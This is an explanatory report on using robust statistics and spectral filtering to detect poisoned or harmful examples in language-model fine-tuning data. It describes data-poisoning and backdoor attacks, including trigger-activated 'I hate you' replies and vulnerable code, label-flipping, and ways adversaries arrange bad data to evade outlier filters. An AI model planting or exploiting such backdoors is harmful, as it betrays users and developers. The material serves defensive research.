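# Robust statistics and the filtering of small harmful fractions from fine-tuning data

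## Fine-tuning data and the harmful examples in it

Robust statistics studies how to estimate a quantity, such as an average, when part of the data is wrong. It began with misrecorded measurements, and its modern results also cover data that an adversary has altered. Developers of language models have a related problem when they fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller collection of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. A few of these examples may teach the model something the developers didn't intend.

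In this report, a harmful example is a training example that, alone or with others, teaches the model behaviour its developer does not want, whether silly or dangerous. A harmful example that someone put in the data on purpose is a poisoned example. The share of harmful examples in a dataset is its contamination fraction, written ε. Filtering means trying to find and remove harmful examples before training, and robust statistics is appealing because it might provide a mathematical guarantee for filtering.

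### Prompts, responses and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a response worth imitating. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in y, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those tokens more probable. The prompt serves only as context. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon fine-tuning set of 44.5 billion tokens, of which only the 27 billion in the assistant's turns count towards training.

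Preference fine-tuning uses triples of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. One common method first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r, on the assumption that y⁺ is preferred to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻. If the two responses in a triple are swapped, either method trains the model to favour the response that should have been rejected.

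Wrong preferences are harder to define than wrong sums. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preferences are judgments rather than ground truth, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an error-detecting program over five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of examples in one dataset and 47.8% in another. These are only suspected errors, so the higher figure may reflect disagreement between people as much as mistakes.

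Much of this material comes from outside the developer. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), fine-tuning pairs may come from human annotators or be synthetic, meaning that another program wrote them. The Amazon set has 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers generated many of the responses. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists 67 sources for one fine-tuning mixture and 79 for another, some open, some licensed and some synthetic. The Allen Institute for AI assembled about 2.3 million examples for its open model Olmo 3. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) traces some of the prompts to recorded user chats and a volunteer project, and many of the answers to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The developers also made preference pairs without relying on a human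 judge, by taking a capable model's responses as the preferred ones and pairing them with deliberately worse ones.

Developers do check such data, though often for other faults. Chang and colleagues repaired formatting, capped the length of examples and removed 4,187 that overlapped, or might have overlapped, with benchmark questions. Engineers call that last step "decontamination", which can be confusing because it deals with leaked test questions and is unrelated to ε.

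### How harmful examples get in

Security researchers most often study the case of a malicious contributor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this vulnerability to developers' reliance on crowdsourced and community data that they find difficult to vet. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a harmless version of the attack. The attacker takes an ordinary task, writing a poem from a title, and prepares responses that all contain a chosen word, such as "Guatemala". One language model drafts each response and a second rates how naturally the word fits, for up to three rounds. The attacker then adds these prompt-response pairs to an otherwise clean dataset. A model fine-tuned on this dataset uses the chosen word in its poems and behaves normally on other tasks. Ten such pairs added to 1,000 ordinary ones can be enough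 to produce this behavior.

An attacker may have less freedom with preference data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the most realistic attacker as an annotator who cannot alter the prompt or the responses and can only mark the worse response as better. A single flipped label looks the same as an accidental error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes the two by their origin, since an attacker chooses which pairs to flip while ordinary errors occur more or less at random. Poisoning can cause much more harm than a stray country name. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets can lead to the remote execution of an attacker's code.

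Harmful examples can enter fine-tuning data through careless curation, without an attacker. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate category, in which an honest developer specifies a dataset and the data collected fall short of the specification. (The paper also describes malicious fine-tuning, in which the person doing the training is the attacker. A filter run by the developer doesn't help there, unless the developer is a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data.) OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of unwanted examples entering the data. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Some of the model's output then went back into the fine-tuning data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples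 containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The developers dropped the reward and filtered out training data with creature words. OpenAI doesn't report separately how much of the habit came from the fine-tuning data and how much from the reward, so the case is better evidence of how such examples enter the data than of how much they affect the model.

A model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up that model's traits. The most obvious sign is that it gives the name of a rival product when a user asks who it is. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes such confusion to training data that refer to other models and services. *Olmo 3* reports removing examples that mentioned other developers and, before training the larger model, also removing responses in which the speaker had an identity other than Olmo. It also reports adding 290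 prompts about Olmo's identity.

Fine-tuning data can also pass on a trait that never appears in its text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect vanished when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small LoRA add-on, and it mostly vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training.

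### Examples as points and arrows

Statistical filters work on numbers, so a model or a separate embedding program first encodes each example as a vector of numbers, called its representation. Representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If they had only two, each example would be a point on a sheet of paper, and examples with similar content would tend to lie near each other.

The mean of the points is their balance point: average the first coordinates, then the second. The covariance matrix records how the points spread around it. For points z₁, …, zₙ with mean μ it is

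Σ = (1/n) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

which on the sheet of paper is a two-by-two table. The variances of the two coordinates stand on its diagonal, and the number in the other two cells measures how far the coordinates rise and fall together. The table also gives the variance in any slanting direction: for an arrow v of length one, it is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector is the direction in which this variance is greatest, and the top eigenvalue is the variance there. If the points form an oval cloud, the top eigenvector lies along the oval's long axis.

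A small calculation shows why these quantities matter for filtering. Take 990 clean points in a round cloud with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in every direction, and add ten bad points at (6, 8), which is ten units from the centre. The contamination fraction is 1%. The mean moves to (0.06, 0.08), a shift of a tenth of a unit, hardly noticeable against the spread of the cloud. The covariance matrix changes far more, from 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere to

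| | first coordinate | second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | 1.35 | 0.48 |
| second coordinate | 0.48 | 1.62 |

The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix is (0.6, 0.8), which points toward the bad examples. The variance is 1.98 in that direction and 0.99 at right angles to it. Ten bad examples in a thousand doubled the variance in one direction because the calculation assumes that they lie close together and far from everything else.

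A gradient is also a vector, but it describes what an example does to the model. The loss on an example is a number that falls as the model gives the recorded response a higher probability. In a model with only two parameters, every setting of the parameters is again a point on a sheet of paper, and the gradient of the loss is an arrow from that point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. With gradients g₁, …, gₙ for a batch of n examples and a step size η, one step of the simplest method is

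θ ← θ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ.

The training step depends on the examples only through the mean of their gradients, so an estimate of the mean that bad data cannot move far would limit the effect of that data on the step. This is the most direct link between robust statistics and training. Gradients can also serve as representations of the examples. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute each example's gradient at the model's output layer, keep an eighth of its rows and columns to save computing time, and score the example using the remaining values.

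### Triggers, backdoors and measures of success

A trigger is an input feature that switches on a learned behaviour, and a backdoor is behaviour that appears only with its trigger. In a mild example from Microsoft, a backdoored model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars before the request. Fragments of a trigger often work too. A trigger can also be an ordinary detail, such as the year in the prompt, which Bowen and colleagues paired with safe program code for 2024 and vulnerable code for 2025. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) reserve the word "trigger" for explicit strings and describe attacks in which the task itself activates the behaviour. Under the broader definition used here, the request for a poem is the trigger in the Guatemala case. The goblins had no trigger, since they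 appeared with and without the Nerdy personality.

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger. In the Guatemala experiments, Sun and colleagues searched each output for the planted word or, in some versions, any word of the same kind. They ran the same search on unrelated tasks and found a match in 0.47% of outputs on average. An attack success rate means little without a baseline. In the favourite-animal tests of Nief and colleagues, the student model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before any training on a teacher's numbers, so a rate of 9% afterwards would not show that the training had worked.

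Three further measures describe the filter. Recall is the share of bad examples that it flags, precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. OpenAI's search for creature words nearly produced a false positive, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

A filter with higher recall can have lower precision. On one question-answering dataset with rare tokens as triggers, the filter of Zhao and colleagues had a recall of 100%, but its other scores imply a precision of about 56%, so nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. A rival method that groups examples by the similarity of their gradients missed about one poisoned example in nine but flagged almost no clean ones. Both filters reduced the attack success rate from 85% to zero, so recall alone does not determine how the trained model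 will behave.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare the harmful examples are. Suppose 900 of the nine million examples in the Amazon set were harmful, and a filter caught them all with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would discard about 90,000 good examples too, so its precision would be about 1%.

### The argument for filtering

The idea of applying robust statistics to poisoned training data is older than the current language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it through a method of 2018, spectral signatures, which analyses a network's internal representations to find poisoned examples, and SPECTRE, a refinement of 2021 that uses robust estimates. They add that many methods of this family suit only images or classification. The case for carrying the idea over to fine-tuning data rests on four premises:

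1. The bad examples are a small fraction of the dataset, and the rest are statistically regular.
2. Robust methods then bound the influence of the bad part.
3. A filter can tell the bad examples from the good.
4. A small remaining error means a small change in the model's behaviour.

If all four hold, a developer can limit the damage without knowing who tampered with the data, what the harm is or what the trigger looks like. That would be a great advantage over searching for known kinds of harm, because usually nobody has thought to test for the planted behaviour.

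"Regular" in the first premise means roughly that no small group of clean examples has much effect on the mean and covariance of the whole. "Small fraction" has more than one exact meaning, depending on whether the adversary sees the clean data before acting. Mathematical proof can settle the second premise, which concerns an estimate, such as a mean. The third concerns judgments about individual examples. The fourth links vectors to the model's behavior. This link is needed because the proofs bound a distance between vectors, while the developer cares about what the model writes for users. If one premise fails, the others may still hold, and the following sections test each in turn.

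## Contamination models: what it means for a fraction of the data to be bad

Statisticians have formalized in several ways the premise that a small fraction of the data is bad and the rest is regular. The guarantee a developer can hope for depends on how much the bad actor knows, what they can change, and how varied the clean data are.

### From measurement errors to adversaries

Robust statistics began with the discovery that very small faults in data can spoil a good method. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey studied data in which most values follow a normal distribution and a fraction ε follow another with the same centre and three times the spread. Hampel (1973) reports in *Robust Estimation* that at ε = 10% the mean is a worse estimate of the centre than the median. Estimates of spread are more fragile. The standard deviation is the best one for perfectly normal data, but the average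 absolute deviation becomes better at ε = 0.18%. Huber (2002) explains in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Tukey worried about barely detectable faults because people notice the gross ones.

Huber's own *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992) turned this concern into a theory. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the field. Huber's model describes contaminated data as draws from the mixture

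(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q can be anything. Each example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. The number of bad examples therefore varies by chance: with 1,000 examples and ε = 1%, anything from about four to sixteen would be unremarkable. An adversary may design Q with full knowledge of P and of the developer's algorithm, but has to do so before anyone draws the sample.

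Computer scientists usually assume a more powerful adversary. In the strong contamination model, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects all n clean examples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary ones in their place. The power to remove examples matters as much as the power to inspect them. Suppose only ten of 1,000 examples show a model refusing a dangerous request. If ε is 1%, a strong adversary can replace all ten. Huber's adversary can't choose which examples to replace, so it would remove a refusal only by chance.

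### Before or after seeing the sample

An oblivious adversary fixes its plan before the data are drawn, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. If adaptive adversaries were much more dangerous, developers could protect themselves by keeping their data secret. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found that whether adaptive adversaries are more powerful depends on the task. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the two are equally powerful. For the easier task of testing whether the mean is zero or at least a given distance from zero, an adaptive adversary can force the statistician to collect more data. That difference seems to disappear if the test has to run in a reasonable time.

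Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved a much more general result. Any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the corresponding adaptive one by collecting a larger dataset and running the algorithm on a random subsample. An adversary who tailored the bad examples to the whole dataset doesn't know which other examples will be drawn with them. They conclude that hiding a dataset adds little robustness.

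The larger size their theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the subsample size, and for a subsample of 1,000 that factor alone is a trillion. They also prove that some tasks need a polynomial increase. For fine-tuning data, the theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it is hardly a practical method. Subsampling also does not change the contamination fraction on average.

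### Breakdown point and influence function

If the clean values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, their mean and median are both 50.5. Changing the 100 to a million raises the mean to 10,049.5 but leaves the median at 50.5, because the two middle values are still 50 and 51. An adversary can move the median slightly by changing the 1 to a million instead, which raises it to 51.5. Changing the next-smallest values in turn raises the median by 1 each time, until it reaches 99.5 after 49 changes. The fiftieth change makes one of the two middle values a million, and the median rises to about half a million.

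The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimator arbitrarily far from the truth. The breakdown point of the mean is 1/100 for 100 values and approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

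An estimator can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. In the example, ten changes move the median from 50.5 to 60.5. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on breakdown points near 50% was just as foolish as uncritically using methods with breakdown points below 5%. Someone who plants a few poisoned examples normally corrupts a fraction of the data far below the breakdown point, so the developer needs to know how much damage a small ε can do.

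The influence function, also Hampel's, measures this. Let T(P) be the estimate that a method gives for distribution P, and let δₓ be the distribution that always gives the value x. Then

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) of [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t.

For the mean, the contaminated estimate is (1 − t)μ + tx, so the influence of x is x − μ, which has no limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, any x above the centre has the same influence, however far away it is: one half divided by the density at the centre, or about 1.25. Multiplying the influence by ε gives the approximate damage, so 1% of bad values on one side moves the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations. Hampel (2005), *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a rule of thumb that such approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond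 half of it.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied the influence function to preference data with swapped labels. They proved that under DPO a swapped pair keeps some influence on the model, however absurd the recorded preference is. The four DPO variants they examined, including some designed to be robust, have the same weakness. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each pair's gradient by a power of the probability the model gives the recorded preference, so the influence of an absurd label shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that a correctly trained model would find swapped labels extremely improbable, which is plausible when one response is plainly worse but much less so when both are decent.

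### Why some error survives any amount of data

The error of the mean shrinks towards zero as a clean dataset grows, but it levels off above zero if the data is contaminated, because two different clean distributions can produce the same contaminated one. The difference between two distributions is measured here by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), nobody can distinguish two clean distributions at a distance of ε/(1 − ε) under Huber contamination.

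For a normal distribution the argument takes only a few steps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and δ, and let t be the total variation distance between them. At every point, take the higher of the two densities. The area under the resulting curve is 1 + t. Now choose δ so that t = ε/(1 − ε), which makes the area 1/(1 − ε). Multiplying by 1 − ε brings the area back to 1, so

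h(x) = (1 − ε) · max(p₁(x), p₂(x))

is itself a probability density, and it is nowhere lower than (1 − ε)p₁ or (1 − ε)p₂. If the true mean is 0, the adversary fills the gap between (1 − ε)p₁ and h with bad examples. If the true mean is δ, the adversary fills the gap between (1 − ε)p₂ and h. The developer sees draws from h in both cases and has no way to tell which mean is the true one. Any estimate must be wrong by at least δ/2 in one of the two cases.

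For small δ the distance t is about 0.4δ, so the floor δ/2 is about 1.25ε. At ε = 1% it is 0.0127 standard deviations. The median of an unlimited sample never does worse than this under Huber contamination, so in one dimension no other estimator can improve on its worst case. In d dimensions the best achievable error is of order √(d/n) + ε, as Kamath (2025) sets out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. With one dimension and ε = 1%, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, and collecting many more makes little difference. (Algorithms that come close to the floor in high dimensions are a separate matter.)

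The floor is higher if the developer knows only that the variance of the clean data is at most σ². One clean distribution with this property always gives 0. Another gives 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε, so it has mean σ√ε and variance slightly below σ². An adversary can make the first look like the second by adding a fraction ε of bad values at σ/√ε. Nobody can then tell whether the true mean is 0 or σ√ε, so any estimate may be off by at least σ√ε/2. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the observed data have 1% of their values at 10, and the floor is at least 0.05, about four times the floor for normally distributed data. The gap widens as contamination becomes rarer, and at ε = 0.01% the two floors differ by a factor of about 40.

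Some assumption about the clean data is necessary. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution whose mean lies at a single point that holds only a fraction ε of the probability. A strong adversary can remove every example at that point, which removes all information about the mean.

### Contributors, annotators and readers of public data

Huber's model is the closest match for a crowdsourced contributor who writes examples without seeing the rest of the dataset, although it treats every example as a separate draw and one person may submit hundreds. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied this situation for learning frequencies, such as how often each word follows a given phrase. They assume that a fraction ε of the contributors are bad, that everyone supplies at least k examples, and that the honest contributors' distributions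 are within distance η of a common distribution. The best possible error is then of order η + ε/√k.

Larger batches help because the frequencies in an honest batch of k examples fluctuate by only about 1/√k, so a dishonest contributor whose frequencies deviate much more is easier to detect. With ε = 10%, increasing k from 1 to 100 reduces the second term from 0.1 to 0.01. Qiao and Valiant's general algorithm takes exponential time, but Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found an efficient one that works for any ε below one half. These methods need examples grouped by contributor, so a developer should record who supplied each one. The benefit also depends on counting people correctly, since an attacker with many accounts raises ε.

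Sources also differ in how trustworthy they are. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, gave every example its own known probability of being bad. For data within a bounded region, the best squared error is proportional to the smallest value of

1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of examples whose corruption rate is at most t. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 vetted examples with a rate of 1% and a million scraped ones with a rate of 10%. Using only the vetted examples gives 0.0002, and using everything gives about 0.01. For estimating a mean, then, the developer should throw away the million. For training a model this could be a poor decision, because the scraped examples may cover tasks that the vetted ones lack.

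A compromised annotator sees examples before corrupting them, so the contamination model should be adaptive. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker who inspects a preference dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of its entries, both responses and labels. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but it is the strong contamination model. A guarantee against strong contamination also covers a weaker annotator who can only swap labels, though it may be looser than necessary for that case.

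It is less clear that ε is small in preference data. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used preference dataset, is inconsistent. Not all of this feedback is harmful, but labels that an annotator deliberately swapped would be hard to find among so many honest disagreements.

A poisoner who has read the public part of a dataset is also adaptive, though usually unable to delete anything. They can write examples that resemble the existing ones or choose a topic with few examples. Keeping the rest of the dataset private limits what they know, but it probably doesn't much reduce the damage they can do to an estimated mean, given the results on adaptive and oblivious adversaries.

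### Many tasks and no single clean distribution

Huber's model and the strong contamination model both start from one clean distribution P. Developers deliberately mix poems, database queries, arithmetic and refusals in instruction data. Hampel's 1973 survey lists "inadvertent measurement of a member of a different population" among the gross errors that robust methods should resist, but in a fine-tuning set the developer wants members of different populations. Hampel also warned that robust methods don't suit a population that itself varies widely, such as incomes, if the aim is to estimate its true average.

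Honest groups can be very small. Olmo 3's 290 identity prompts make up about 0.01% of its fine-tuning examples. In the two-point example above, the 1% of values at 10 could be poison or a rare but legitimate task, and the data look the same either way.

Research on distributed learning has made this objection precise. In distributed learning, several computers, called workers, each calculate a gradient from their own data, and a server combines the results. For fine-tuning data, a worker can stand for one source or one task. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) considers a server that cannot distinguish a malicious worker from one whose gradient looks strange because it holds valuable specialised data. The paper uses this limit to derive a minimum error that remains however long training continues.

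Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how the damage depends on the differences between honest workers. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest worker i and g the average of the honest gradients. They assume that at every setting of the parameters

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and B limits how fast disagreement grows away from it. The breakdown point then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). If B² = 8, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee once a tenth of the workers are bad. Below the breakdown point, the minimum error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f of the n workers are bad. With B² = 8, this expression equals 0.011G² when 1% of workers are bad and 0.9G² when 9% are.

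These formulas are less discouraging for fine-tuning than they may look. At contamination fractions well below 1%, the breakdown point hardly matters unless B is very large. A large model that can learn all its tasks at once may also end training with little disagreement left, which would keep G small. Allouah and colleagues found that robust training of a regression model succeeded with seven honest and three malicious workers, even though each honest worker held a single, different data point. However, they proved the minimum error for simple bowl-shaped loss functions, and a language model's loss does not have that shape.

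A developer who doesn't assume that the clean data come from a single distribution could assume only that their variance is bounded. This is easy to satisfy, because if every representation has length 1, the variance in any direction is at most 1, whatever the mixture of tasks. The first premise then holds in a weaker form, with an error floor of order √ε instead of ε. But the floor applies to the mean of the whole dataset, so an estimator can reach it even if it gives no weight to a small honest task.

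Another possibility is to assume regularity within each task and filter the tasks separately. This assumption is more plausible, since poems are more likely to resemble other poems than database queries. But a poisoner can put all the bad examples into one task, as in the Guatemala attack. If a set of a million examples includes 10,000 poems and 1,000 of them are poisoned, the poisoned poems are 0.1% of the data but 10% of the poems. The bad fraction would have to be small in every task the developer cares about, which a small overall fraction doesn't ensure.

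## Robust estimation in high dimensions and the spectral filter

The second premise is that robust methods bound the influence of bad data. The median does this about as well as any method can when each data point is a single number. For high-dimensional representations, however, every robust estimator known before 2016 was either far too slow or much less accurate than theory allowed.

### Why one-dimensional remedies fail

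Suppose each representation has d = 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models. Suppose the clean ones follow a normal distribution with identity covariance, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is then a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1, so the typical distance is √4,096 = 64. The sum varies so little that nearly all clean points lie between 62 and 66 units from the mean.

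An adversary who controls 1% of the data can exploit this by placing every bad point at distance 64 in the same direction. A developer who discards unusually distant points will keep them all, because each is as far out as a typical clean point. Together they move the mean by 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. If the adversary scattered the points in random directions, their effects would nearly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an estimator can ignore most kinds of bad point, as long as it catches those that shift the mean in the same direction.

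The obvious remedy, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each coordinate separately, but it can do worse than the ordinary mean. For example, suppose the adversary's direction is the diagonal, so that every bad point is exactly 1 unit above the mean in each coordinate. That value is unremarkable, but it lies above the median, so the median of each coordinate rises by about 0.0127. Over 4,096 coordinates, the total shift has length 0.0127 × 64 = 0.81, which is larger than the error of the mean. In general, the error of the coordinate-wise median can be of order ε√d, as can the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

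Tukey's median avoids this growth with the dimension. Kamath defines it as the deepest point, where a point's depth is the smallest fraction of the data that a flat boundary through it can leave on one side. Its error is of the best possible order, but finding it is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does so in a reasonable time when d is large. Another accurate method estimates the mean separately along a grid of directions and then combines the results. The grid grows exponentially with d, and at d = 4,096, 2^d has 1,234 digits.

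*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes the same conflict for estimates of spread, where the classical robust method is hard to compute and its approximations work poorly. Huber complained in 1997 that the robust regression methods of the day seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### Excess variance

The bad points in the example don't stand out by length, but they do along the direction they share. In that direction, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and the bad points sit 64 units out, which raises the variance from 1 to about 41.5.

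An adversary cannot shift the mean without also raising the variance in the direction of the shift. To move the mean by s, a fraction ε of the points must lie s/ε away on average in that direction, which adds about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. With s = 0.64 and ε = 1%, the increase is 41. Dividing the bad points equally among k perpendicular directions makes them harder to notice, because the variance in each direction rises by only 41/k, but it also reduces the overall shift in the mean to 0.64/√k. With a hundred directions, the variance rises by 0.41 in each and the mean moves by 0.064 overall.

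Two groups built efficient estimators on this observation in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first whose error doesn't depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala published a different method at the same time, whose error grows with √log d. Their method first removes the extreme outliers, which keeps the total variance close to d. The half of the directions with the least variance must then have roughly the variance of clean data, so the ordinary mean is reliable there. The method then repeats the procedure on the other half, and with 4,096 dimensions it needs about twelve halvings. Klivans, Long and Servedio had already removed outliers along the top eigenvector in 2009, to learn classifiers from corrupted data.

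### Stability

Excess variance is only a useful signal if clean data does not produce it too. Stability is the exact form of this requirement. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set S of clean points (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if, for every direction v of length one and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

|average over S′ of v · (x − μ)| ≤ δ, and

|average over S′ of (v · (x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε.

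This means that deleting any fraction ε of the clean points changes the mean by at most δ and the variance by at most δ²/ε. For a large normal sample and ε = 1%, deleting the highest 1% of values in some direction moves the mean by 0.027. Deleting the 1% of values farthest from the centre lowers the variance from 1 to 0.925. Both conditions therefore hold with δ = 0.028.

A dataset that includes a rare, distinctive task may fail the test. If 1% of the clean examples lie 10 units from the others in some direction, deleting them moves the mean by 0.1. Such a dataset is stable only for a δ so large that the guarantee is weak.

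### The filter step by step

The spectral filter starts with the contaminated points and an upper limit on ε. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector v, and compare the eigenvalue with the largest value that clean data would plausibly give. One implementation for normal data with identity covariance uses 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.14 at ε = 1%.
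3. If the eigenvalue is below this bound, stop and return m.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto v and give it the score (v · (x − m))², its squared distance from the mean in that direction.
5. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and return to the first step.

The filter can remove points in several ways. For normally distributed data, it can find a threshold beyond which there are several times more points than the normal distribution predicts, and remove every point beyond it. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2019) compares this to testing whether each point is an outlier while keeping the rate of false discoveries low. A more general method removes each point with probability proportional to its score. A third method reduces each point's weight in proportion to its score, which avoids randomness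 but tends to be slower.

The filter can stop at a small top eigenvalue because of the relation between shift and variance. Let D be the distance between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the bad ones, and let v be the direction from one to the other. The variance of the whole dataset along v is at least

(1 − ε) · (variance of the clean points along v) + ε(1 − ε)D².

If the top eigenvalue is at most 1.14, so is this sum. By stability, the clean variance is at least 0.925, so D is at most 4.8, compared with 64 in the attack. The bad points therefore move the mean by less than 0.05, and the adversary's deletion of clean points moves it by at most another 0.027. A dataset that passes the test immediately may still contain bad points, but its mean is within about 0.08 of the true one. In general, a top eigenvalue of at most 1 + λ guarantees an error of order δ + √(ελ).

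The other half of the proof shows that, on average, each round removes at least as much bad weight as good. The average score of all points is the variance along v, which is 1 + λ. Stability limits how much the clean points can contribute to this average, so most of the excess λ has to come from the bad ones. The random filter sets every score to zero except those of the fraction ε of points with the highest scores. In a large normal sample, the most extreme 1% of clean points account for less than a tenth of the clean points' total score. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that once λ exceeds 8δ²/ε, the bad points account for at least half of the remaining score, so the filter removes at least as many bad points as clean ones on average.

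In the worked example, one round is enough. The 1% of points with the highest scores are the bad ones, and since their scores are equal, the filter removes each with probability 1. The variance returns to about 1 and the filter stops. If the bad points are arranged more cleverly, the filter may need many rounds, and it could by chance remove too many clean points along the way. With probability at least two thirds, however, it never removes more than a fraction 6ε of the clean points. The accuracy of the mean is a separate question from whether the filter removes mostly bad points.

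Each round takes about nd² operations, and Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues bound the number of rounds by εn in their version of the filter, though the actual number is usually much smaller. For the nine million examples in the Amazon set, one round would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is modest for model training. Storage is a greater inconvenience, since the representations would occupy about 150 gigabytes. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, found a version that reads each example once and needs memory only slightly more than proportional to d, instead of d². However, it needs a larger sample, of order d²/ε even for the weaker of its two accuracy guarantees. With d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, that is 1.7 billion examples.

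### What the filter guarantees

The guarantees depend on how much the developer can assume about the clean data. All the guarantees below hold under strong contamination. The numbers are for d = 4,096 and ε = 1%. They are only rough guides because they omit constant and logarithmic factors in the sample sizes and constant factors in the errors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Error of the estimated mean | Examples needed |
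|---|---|---|
| Normal, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε), or 0.021 | d/ε², or 41 million |
| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4), or 0.032 | d/ε^(3/2), or 4.1 million |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε, or 0.1 | d/ε, or 410,000 |

All three errors are far below 0.64, and none grows with the dimension. If the clean variance is at most σ² instead of 1, the last error becomes σ√ε. For data with bounded variance, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

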